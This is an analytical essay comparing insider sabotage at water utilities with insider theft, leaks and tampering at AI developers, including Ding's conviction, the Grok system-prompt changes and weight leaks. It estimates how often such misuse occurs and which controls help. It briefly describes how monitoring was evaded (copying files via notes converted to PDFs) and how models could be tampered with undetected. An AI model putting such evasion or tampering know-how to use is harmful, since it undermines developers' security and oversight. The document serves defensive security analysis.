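Other employees responded before chlorine levels became dangerous, according to DHS. Calter also told residents that the town had acted in time. It is unclear what alerted the staff. They probably had some time to act, because the water already in the pipes contained chlorine and the level would have fallen gradually as new water mixed in. Residents heard about the incident from Calter's letter of 28 July 2023, eight months after it happened.

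In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Bullock on one count of tampering with a water system and two of making false statements to federal investigators. A year later he pleaded guilty to the tampering count only, and the false statements remain allegations. Prosecutors asked for a year and a day in prison, but in July 2025 the judge sentenced him to time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release.

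DHS describes Bullock as disgruntled, but prosecutors gave no motive in their announcement. CBS News reports that the pumping station is locked, but a lock does little to stop a water worker who has a key.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Job status | Access | Act | Detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Former site supervisor for a contractor; resigned two to three months earlier | Contractor's station computer and software, and a matching radio | Sent false commands to sewage pumping stations over several weeks | Engineers recorded radio traffic after repeated faults | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled; marine life died |
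| Ellsworth County, 2019 | Former employee; resigned two to three months earlier | Shared account and passcode that nobody had changed | Shut down the plant and turned off a filter | An operator found the plant stopped and his own access cut off | No effect on customers' water, according to the utility |
| Discovery Bay, 2021 | Former technician for a contractor; resigned about five weeks earlier | Remote-access software he had installed while employed | Uninstalled the plant's main software | Staff found the software disabled a day later | Potential threat to the water supply; $44,250 in restitution |
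| Stoughton, 2022 | Serving employee | Entry to a pumping station | Turned off the chlorine pump | Other employees responded; what alerted them is unclear | Insufficiently disinfected water entered the supply |

All four men knew the system from working on it, and they mostly used functions that plants need, such as stopping a pump, changing a station's settings or removing a program. Only Boden disguised where his commands came from, and he used the contractor's own equipment to do it. None of the four is known to have broken a password or exploited an unknown flaw in the software. Defences against outside hackers would have done little to stop people who already had the means to get in.

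Three of the five people had resigned, and they acted within about three months of leaving. An employer that took precautions only when dismissing someone would have missed all three. Adam Flanagan, the dismissed meter-reader engineer, waited longer. He left the manufacturer in November 2013 and carried out his attacks in the spring of 2014, according to *Fired Employee Hacks and Shuts Down Smart Water Readers in Five US Cities* (Dissent, 2017). Five people are too few to show when the danger is greatest.

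The ways they gained access were less alike. Only the Kansas utility had clearly forgotten to change a password. Boden used equipment that the contractor should have had, Gallo used a connection he had set up himself, and Bullock could enter the station because he still worked for the town. Abrams and Weiss observed that organisations often overlook contractors' staff as a possible source of attack, and Boden and Gallo had both worked for contractors.

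People asked who had been in the system only after a plant stopped, software disappeared or pumps behaved strangely. In Kansas, the login looked like any other until the plant shut down. Misuse can be detected this way when it interrupts a service that somebody is watching, but copying model weights doesn't interrupt one.

The harm depended heavily on how quickly staff understood what had happened. The operator in Kansas could see at once that the plant had stopped, and drove there to check. At Maroochy, engineers spent weeks looking for faults in a new installation, while Boden returned repeatedly and changed the number he was using when they detected him. Even after Yager confronted the false station on the network, Boden still had his equipment and was able to continue the attack. The sewage spilled ten days later.

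The type of act also mattered. Turning off the chlorine while water keeps flowing is harder to notice than shutting down a whole plant, and it puts customers directly at risk, whereas a short shutdown is fairly safe. The Stoughton case required the least technical skill of the three American cases, but it is the only one in which prosecutors said that inadequately treated water had entered the supply.

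The evidence that revenge was the motive in these cases is limited. Boden had a clear grievance, having lost his job at one organisation and been refused one at the other. DHS calls Bullock disgruntled without explaining why. Travnichek said he could not remember, and Gallo's reasons are not public. A utility that looked only for open resentment might have had reason to worry about Boden, but nothing published shows that Travnichek or Gallo displayed any.

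The sentences in the American cases are a poor measure of how serious each act was, because they reflect the law, the plea agreements and the defendants' circumstances as well as the danger. Gallo served his sentence at home, and Bullock spent about a day in custody. Flanagan never interfered with water treatment but received a harsher sentence than either, with prison time and, as Jerome (2017) reported in *Water Utility Hacker Disrupts East Coast's Remote Metering*, a $40,000 fine.

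Public accounts of the American cases also include very little about what the utilities changed afterwards. WaterISAC used the Kansas case to remind its members to change shared passwords when someone leaves, but that advice does not show what Post Rock did. The cases therefore don't show which changes worked, or whether the same person could have got in again a year later.

Other cases probably never became public. In *Insider Threat*, WaterISAC called the Kansas indictment the first known disclosure of an incident then two years old, and attributed such gaps to voluntary reporting and organisations' reluctance to disclose. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), by a committee of water-resources engineers, noted that no comprehensive public compilation of such incidents existed. The cases that become public are likely to be those that disrupted operations, caused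 a spill or led to a prosecution. An insider who looked around a control system without changing anything would be unlikely to appear among them.

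## What insiders at AI developers have done

In most of the AI cases below, someone took information or allegedly tried to, whereas the water insiders interfered with equipment. The AI cases are also less settled in law. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the only AI-developer insider in this group convicted by a jury, and he is appealing. The other cases rest on a criminal charge, a civil dispute or a company's own account.

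| Case | Act | Latest known legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Copied confidential files about AI data centres | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | Allegedly took confidential files, including code | Civil suit; denies wrongdoing |
| Unnamed former OpenAI employee, 2026 | Allegedly sent files on an unreleased device to personal accounts | Allegation in a court filing; Apple disputes it |
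| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Allegedly hid a recorder in an executive meeting room | Charged; judge allowed release on bond |
| LLaMA, Meta, 2023 | Someone published the weights | Leaker not publicly identified |
| Mistral model, 2024 | A customer's employee published the weights | Company's account only |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Allegedly disrupted the training of a model | Dismissed, then sued by the company |
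| Grok, xAI, 2025 | Staff changed the chatbot's instructions without approval | Company's account only |

### Taking secrets

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. For this work, the company gave him access to confidential information about its chips, the software that coordinates them and the models they support. He began copying some of it to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his first indictment in March 2024. He kept uploading files from time to time until 2 May 2023.

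Google had software meant to stop confidential data from leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got past it by copying material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading the PDFs. Such software often checks for particular files or labels, and a PDF made from pasted notes may match neither.

The first indictment alleged that the former Google engineer stole more than 500 files. A later one alleged more than 1,000, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported, and the trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the network cards that carry data between them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found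 Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

About three weeks after Ding's first upload, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022, meeting investors while still employed by Google, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

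Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023 another Google employee used Ding's badge to enter a Google building, making Ding appear to be at work while he was in China. Like the shared login in Kansas, a badge record does not identify the person who used it. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so closing his Google accounts on his last day would not have recovered any of them.

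On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It had deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient and upheld only the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

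Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China reach the international level in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the last upload, so this is weak evidence of what he intended when he copied the files. His known partners were companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* stresses that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

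On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, and Business Today gives $25,000. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities. The sanctions were a government decision and do not restore the espionage convictions.

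Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it lasted almost a year, which is strong evidence that an engineer with ordinary working access can get documents past a large company's monitoring. It is much weaker evidence that one could steal a model, because a few thousand pages of PDFs usually take up megabytes, while two terabytes of model weights are too large to paste into a note-taking program.

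xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses Xuechen Li of a quicker theft. Li was one of its first engineers and helped to train its chatbot, Grok. According to the lawsuit xAI filed in August 2025, he took trade secrets that July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million in xAI stock, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. xAI says that Li, with a criminal lawyer present, then admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). Li has denied any wrongdoing, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A written admission would be strong evidence, but the description of it comes from the company that is suing him.

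Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li is accused of taking xAI's "entire code base". A code base contains the programs that train and run a model. Developers usually store the weights separately, so the phrase does not establish that Li took any weights.

On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order, which is meant to prevent harm while a case proceeds. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but feared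 that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The judge let Li object to those parts on constitutional grounds.

Lin found enough evidence to justify the order, which requires less proof than finding that Li stole anything. The order depended heavily on Li's cooperation, since it required him to list every place where he had kept xAI's information. A court can punish someone for leaving a copy off such a list, but it cannot be sure that the list is complete.

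xAI sued OpenAI separately that September and lost. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, though she thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI tried again in March with a revised complaint. Lin dismissed that too, finding that it presented routine parts of hiring, such as asking about a candidate's past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). She also held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. OpenAI says that Li never worked there. None of this decides whether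 Li took the files.

In October 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation against a former employee, whom it did not name. This person had come from Apple, stayed six months and then gone back. OpenAI alleges that the employee sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device, including product images and manufacturing data, to personal accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). It says the employee sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, the employee's last day. It also says the employee presented OpenAI's plans to senior leaders at Apple.

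Apple denies the claims. Its lawyers said it had found no OpenAI files on its servers and the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number. Both companies have reasons to argue their side strongly, because Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that former Apple staff took hardware secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI disputes the allegation but has agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, under an agreement that also provides for forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI has not filed a counterclaim over its own files and has asked the court for time to investigate first. Those files concern a consumer product, so even if OpenAI is right, the case is evidence about departing staff in general more than about anyone with access to weights.

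### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive meeting room in San Francisco, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

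According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, and security cameras showed him near it on several dates before the discovery. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (ABC News, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say cameras recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television after he installed the device. Prosecutors accuse him of using his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder that would start when someone spoke and encrypt what it stored. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a second device was allegedly found in an unattended bag on 5 October.

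FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or with acting for a foreign government. No plea had been reported by 14 October, and in November his lawyer, David Rizk, said the defence looked forward to fighting the case.

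OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. That is plausible, since an audio recorder cannot copy a file, but the statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. A recording of researchers discussing how they trained a model could be valuable to a competitor even without the weights. By mid-October, no public information showed what the device had captured or whether investigators had decrypted it. OpenAI described the recorder as sophisticated and said it had evidence of plans to place others. The company used its own AI models to analyse the device and identify who had planted it.

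Senior US officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, and much of the argument since has been about Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had one-way tickets there for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They said Alfozan had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. They also said that after the arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for an earlier flight for Alfozan's wife and son.

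The defence says that Alfozan bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the family planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports an allegation that the Saudi government booked the family's flights, but ABC News distinguishes the tickets Alfozan bought himself from those that officials bought after his arrest. The ABC News account is more convincing because it fits what both sides told the court.

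Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk. At a hearing on 19 October, Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover the whole bail, which he compared to "a blank check". The defence asked again for Alfozan's release in November. It said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

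On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The Jerusalem Post took this to mean that prosecutors had not shown Alfozan was spying on the company. The remark weakens the theory that he acted under foreign direction, but the bond ruling only decided where he would wait for trial and did not settle whether he planted the recorder.

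### State recruitment at Twitter

In an earlier Saudi case, at Twitter, US prosecutors proved in court that one employee had worked for a foreign state. In 2019 they charged two former employees with passing users' private data to Saudi Arabia several years before. Ahmad Abouammo had managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences. He was sentenced to three and a half years in prison and appealed. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial, so the charges against him remain allegations.

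The prosecution of Abouammo relied on evidence of a luxury watch and large payments that prosecutors traced to a Saudi official. Prosecutors have disclosed nothing comparable about Alfozan. They have described an attempt to hire him, which is common in an industry where companies and governments compete for engineers. The Twitter case shows that a state will pay a technology company's staff for access, and that a person it approaches may have no grievance. Twitter had given both men tools that could look up users' details, so neither needed to break in.

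### Leaked weights

AI developers have lost control of model weights at least twice, but no employee of the developer is known to have been responsible in either case. In February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The leaker, who was never publicly identified, could have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop. Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and that July it made the next version available for anyone to download.

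The second leak appeared in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Mensch played down the damage, saying the model was old and the company had distributed it fairly freely.

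Anyone Meta or Mistral had entrusted with the files would count as an insider, just as a utility's contractor would. However, both companies had chosen to let the weights leave their own computers, and Meta had sent them to many people it barely knew. The leaks show how quickly weights spread once outsiders have copies, but they are poor evidence of what an engineer inside a developer would do with access to a model kept on the company's own servers.

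None of these cases establishes that an employee stole the weights of a frontier model. The jury convicted Ding over documents about infrastructure, xAI's accusation against Li concerns trade secrets and code, and the charge against Alfozan concerns sound recordings. Such a theft could still have happened without becoming public, because a developer might not notice the copying, and one that did would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

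### Altered systems

In the cases most like those at water utilities, someone inside a developer changed how a system worked. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

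Chinese media attributed the interference to resentment over how the team allocated computing power. If that is right, the case resembles Maroochy, where an insider with a grievance made a new system fail in ways that could pass for ordinary faults. Training runs often crash or give disappointing results for innocent reasons, which would give a saboteur similar cover. However, the public account comes mostly from ByteDance, which had reasons to blame the intern and to play down the losses.

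Staff at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The prompt is a few pages of ordinary text, so changing it requires no access to the weights and takes effect almost at once. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that the company had reversed it.

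The second change was more disruptive. On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It did not name the person or give a motive, but it acknowledged that they had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

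The person who made the February change breached procedure but apparently meant well, so the incident should not be grouped with the water sabotage. The May change may belong in that group, but nobody outside xAI can tell without knowing the motive. In both incidents, the person's access to the prompt mattered more than technical skill, much as Robert Bullock's access did when he switched off the chlorine pump in Stoughton. xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text.

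Users exposed both changes after noticing evidence of them in Grok's prompt or answers. They would have far less to notice if someone altered a model's training data so that the model misbehaved only in rare circumstances, and restoring the original prompt would not repair the model.

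## Whether the water cases support a prediction about AI developers

The water cases could serve as a warning to AI developers, but only if several other things are true. There seems to be no published version of the argument that spells them out, so these four premises are a reconstruction:

1. Insiders at water utilities have repeatedly misused their access.
2. Certain conditions, such as logins that outlast a job, made the misuse possible.
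3. The same conditions exist at AI developers.
4. What insiders would do at an AI developer is similar enough for the same controls to work.

If all four are true, developers should expect some of their staff to misuse access, and they can borrow remedies from the water industry. The water cases support borrowing the remedies better than they support the prediction that staff will misuse access.

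### How often insiders misuse access

Four insiders have been convicted of interfering with water or sewerage systems. In July 2025, DHS called insiders a "persistent and potentially high-impact threat" to the sector, while noting that the number of reported incidents remained low. Insiders have misused their access more than once, but such misuse could still be very rare, and forecasting it requires a rate.

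A generous count gives five American cases in about 20 years: the three guilty pleas over water treatment, Adam Flanagan's attack on meter readers, and the unexplained Bay Area login. If the country has 50,000 water systems, a round number chosen for illustration, that is five cases in a million system-years. Ten AI developers over three years make 30 developer-years. At the water rate, they would have 30 × 0.000005 = 0.00015 expected cases, or about one chance in 6,700 of a case.

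That estimate is too low. A jury has already convicted a Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and ByteDance says an intern sabotaged its training runs. The calculation has at least two errors.

One problem with the first estimate is that it counts organisations rather than the people who might misuse access. A small utility might let five people control its plant, whereas a large developer might have 1,000 staff with some access worth misusing. With those numbers, which are also only illustrative, the water rate becomes one case per million person-years. Over three years, ten developers would have 30,000 person-years of exposure and could expect 0.03 cases, 200 times the first estimate.

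The other problem is that many cases probably never become public. Insurance Journal's *Hacking of Small Kansas Water Utility System Highlights Risks* (2021) cites a federal report that DHS responded to 25 water cybersecurity incidents in 2015. That is five times the number of insider cases in the 20-year count, though the 25 presumably include many attacks by outsiders.

The table shows how many cases ten developers could expect over three years under different assumptions.

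| Rate calculated per | If every water case became public | If one in 10 did | If one in 100 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| Person with access | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 |

The highest estimate is 20,000 times the lowest. Counting people makes more sense than counting organisations, but nobody knows what share of water cases became public, so even the estimates in the lower row range from almost no cases to one a year.

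Counts also depend on how hard people look. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects insider failures from several industries as lessons for managers of nuclear sites. It cites a study by the US nuclear regulator that found 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. "Possibly deliberate" is a much looser standard than a guilty plea, but a similar search of water utilities' maintenance records might find many more than five cases.

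The water cases are more useful for learning how misuse happens than for estimating how often it happens. The Kansas case is enough on its own to show that a former worker with an unchanged password could shut down a plant from a phone. Estimating the frequency would also require knowing how many former workers had a password that still worked and did not misuse it.

A developer may have good reason to take precautions without knowing how often insiders steal model weights. Bunn and Sagan accept that serious insider threats may be rare at nuclear sites, but argue that the possible consequences justify every reasonably practical precaution. The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous AI model, but it would depend on how much harm a theft could do, and the water cases provide no evidence about that.

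### Whether the conditions made the misuse possible

Investigators found the lapses at water utilities by working backwards from the harm, which makes it hard to tell whether the lapses contributed to it. If nine in ten small utilities shared a login among their staff, most insider cases would involve a shared login even if sharing had no effect on the risk. Nobody seems to have compared the utilities that suffered misuse with similar ones that did not.

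It is clear enough, though, how some lapses allowed misuse, even without a comparison. If the Post Rock district had changed its passcode when Wyatt Travnichek resigned, the old one would not have worked two months later. He might have looked for another way in, but he is not known to have had one. This reasoning does not apply to Robert Bullock in Stoughton, because he still worked for the town and needed to enter pumping stations. His misuse was possible because one trusted person could stop the chlorine alone.

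A larger set of cases suggests that these conditions also arise outside the water sector. CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with the US Secret Service to study about 150 insider crimes in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) covers the 49 cases in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or harm an individual. Former employees committed 59% of these attacks. In 57% of cases the attacker had no authorised access at the time, and 64% of the attackers used remote access.

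Moore and colleagues then examined more closely the 30 sabotage cases with the best records. In 75% of them, the insider had created a way in that the organisation did not know about, such as a hidden account or a remote-administration tool. Rambler Gallo's remote connection at Discovery Bay may have been one. In 93%, the insider exploited weak access controls, including computers that colleagues had left logged in and accounts that stayed open after a dismissal.

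These figures have the same weakness as the water cases, because CERT also started from people who had done harm. Of the 30 saboteurs, 97% had previously worried a supervisor or colleague, but the worrying behaviour included lateness and breaches of the dress code. Many people who are late for work never sabotage anything. Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalise from such comparisons to other cases with any confidence. The crimes are also more than 20 years old, and companies have changed how they manage logins since then.

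The CERT study adds evidence that saboteurs in many industries got in through leftover and hidden access. It also shows the limits of closing accounts, since more than 40% of the saboteurs apparently still had authorised access when they attacked.

### A rural utility and an AI developer

Water utilities and AI developers are very different organisations. Bill Shroyer, the president of the Kansas Rural Water Association and an official in a small Kansas city, told reporters that he knew of no city its size with an IT specialist. If his city hired one, he said, "they better know how to repair pot holes". At a utility like that, the person responsible for cancelling old passwords may also have to fix leaks.

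A leading AI developer has a security department. OpenAI has also had an insider-risk team, whose job included keeping model weights from outsiders, but it dismissed some of the team's members (Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*), so outsiders cannot assume that such protection is permanent. Still, a leading developer can afford a central login system that closes most of an engineer's accounts at once. An unchanged password shared by the whole staff, as in Kansas, is much less likely there.

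However, a larger staff makes it harder to remove access from everyone who leaves. A utility with five operators might lose one every few years. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff and a tenth of them leave each year. If it handles 99% of those 300 departures perfectly, three people a year still leave with some working access. Rapid hiring makes this harder, because each new team creates accounts, tools and permissions that someone must later remember to remove.

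Departing AI staff also have more to gain than departing water operators, who have no use for their old plant's passwords at a new utility. AI researchers often move between direct competitors, and what they know or have copied may be valuable to the next employer.

Experts on AI security consider former staff a serious risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists to rate how feasible various ways of stealing AI techniques would be for different attackers. The specialists judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees, because this route depends more on the defender's failures than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that AI researchers value open discussion and often work at home or while travelling. These findings concern techniques, which are harder to contain than weights, so the comparison with a poorly controlled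 utility is weaker for weights.

Money does not guarantee that an organisation takes insider threats seriously either. Bunn and Sagan describe a "not in my organization" bias, in which institutions that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, officials strengthened her security against attack from outside, but two of her own bodyguards then killed her.

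In another of their examples, a Russian nuclear institute had two radiation detectors outside a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, work in the next building set off the more sensitive one, so staff switched it off for the day. Anyone who worked there would have known when to attempt a theft.

AI developers recruit selectively and compete on speed, so they may be prone to both kinds of mistake. This is an inference from other industries, but there is also some direct evidence. An xAI employee got around the company's review process and changed Grok's instructions, and Anthropic has said that its security standard does not cover insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. The condition behind the Stoughton case, a trusted person who can do serious harm alone, therefore seems to exist at AI developers, but there is much less reason to think that the Kansas condition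 does.

### Why people misuse access

The few motives known from the water cases involve a grievance. AI developers have to consider other motives too, and CERT's research suggests that people who damage systems have sharply different motives from people who steal from them. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 thefts of material such as source code, product designs and business plans, all prosecuted in the United States. The table compares these thefts with the 49 sabotage cases.

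| | Sabotage | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed | About 41% | 75% |
| Had authorised access at the time | About 43% | Almost three-quarters |
| Seemed unhappy at work | 57% | 23% |
| Timing | 92% after a dismissal, dispute or other bad event at work | 56% within a month of leaving |
| Purpose | 84% wanted revenge | 35% wanted an advantage in a new job; 25% gave the material to a foreign company or government |

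Saboteurs were typically former employees with a grudge, while thieves were typically current employees who were allowed to see the material and were looking to move to another job. Linwei Ding fits the pattern for thieves, since he had working access and was founding his own company. Xuechen Li also fits it, if xAI's allegations are true.

Moore and colleagues sorted the thieves into two groups. In 27 cases, a person acting mostly alone took work to a new job or a side business. Many of these people seem to have felt that the material was theirs because they had helped to make it, and 37% took it with no definite plan, in case it proved useful. An engineer who has spent two years training a model might also feel that it is theirs, but it is hard to imagine a water operator feeling that way about a chlorine setting.

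In the other 21 cases, somebody organised the theft to build a competing business or help a rival, sometimes by recruiting colleagues with access to files the organiser couldn't reach. Only 10% of these cases showed signs of dissatisfaction. All 12 thefts for a foreign company or government belong to this group, and on average they cost the victim more than four times as much as domestic thefts.

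Some insiders believe they are doing good. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to show that it needed better security, and hoped for a reward. An AI engineer might likewise publish a model because they believe everyone should have it, or damage one they think is too dangerous to exist. No known case at an AI developer establishes such a motive.

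Other insiders have little choice. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, the robbers held both managers' families hostage until the two men helped them. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. States can also use threats, or they can pay insiders, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. No government or criminal gang backed any of the known water insiders.

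However, many controls work whatever the motive. Cancelling a password stops a bribed engineer as surely as an angry one. Motive matters mainly when a control depends on spotting the likely offender. A manager who watched for unhappy staff might have noticed more than half of the saboteurs in CERT's cases, but fewer than a quarter of the thieves.

Motive also affects how much effort an insider will make. Travnichek used a password he already knew and may have been drunk. Someone stealing a model for a government could prepare for months with expert help. Controls that would have stopped the water insiders are therefore a minimum for an AI developer, and they might not stop a thief backed by a government.

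### Copying a model and tampering with one

Stopping a pump requires permission to change a water plant's controls, whereas stealing model weights requires only permission to read them. A trainee who can only view a plant's readings can do little harm, so a utility can grant that access widely. A developer that copied the water industry's priorities and guarded mainly against unauthorised changes would leave its weights exposed to theft.

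The damage from a stopped pump is largely confined to the area the plant serves, while a copied model may be useful to someone on another continent. Copying also interrupts nothing, so staff would not discover it the way they discovered most of the water incidents.

Tampering with a model is a much closer match to the water cases. An insider might corrupt the training data, interfere with a training run, alter the weights or rewrite the instructions that a chatbot receives. Each requires permission to change something, just as switching off a chlorine pump does. Tampering harms the employer without giving the insider anything to sell, so it suits someone with a grievance. The developer can also usually recover by restoring an earlier version, if it notices the change and has kept a clean copy.

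The comparison is weakest on detection. Water operators can check a chlorine sensor's reading against the value they expect, but AI developers have no equivalent measurement for whether someone has altered a model. Subtle tampering could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than Vitek Boden's interference at Maroochy did.

The water cases are also more valuable for predicting tampering than theft, because there is less direct evidence about tampering at AI companies. Ding's conviction is better evidence about theft from AI companies than any water case. For tampering, developers have only ByteDance's account of its intern and xAI's account of the changes to Grok, whereas the water cases include guilty pleas and a jury's verdict.

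Security planning for AI has concentrated on theft. RAND limited its 2024 framework to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, though it acknowledged that protecting a model from alteration was important. A developer could therefore meet one of RAND's security levels without showing that it could prevent, or even detect, sabotage by its own staff. Many of the measures would help against both theft and sabotage, since a person who cannot reach the weights can neither copy nor change them. But limits on how much data can leave a network do not stop someone from altering a model in place.

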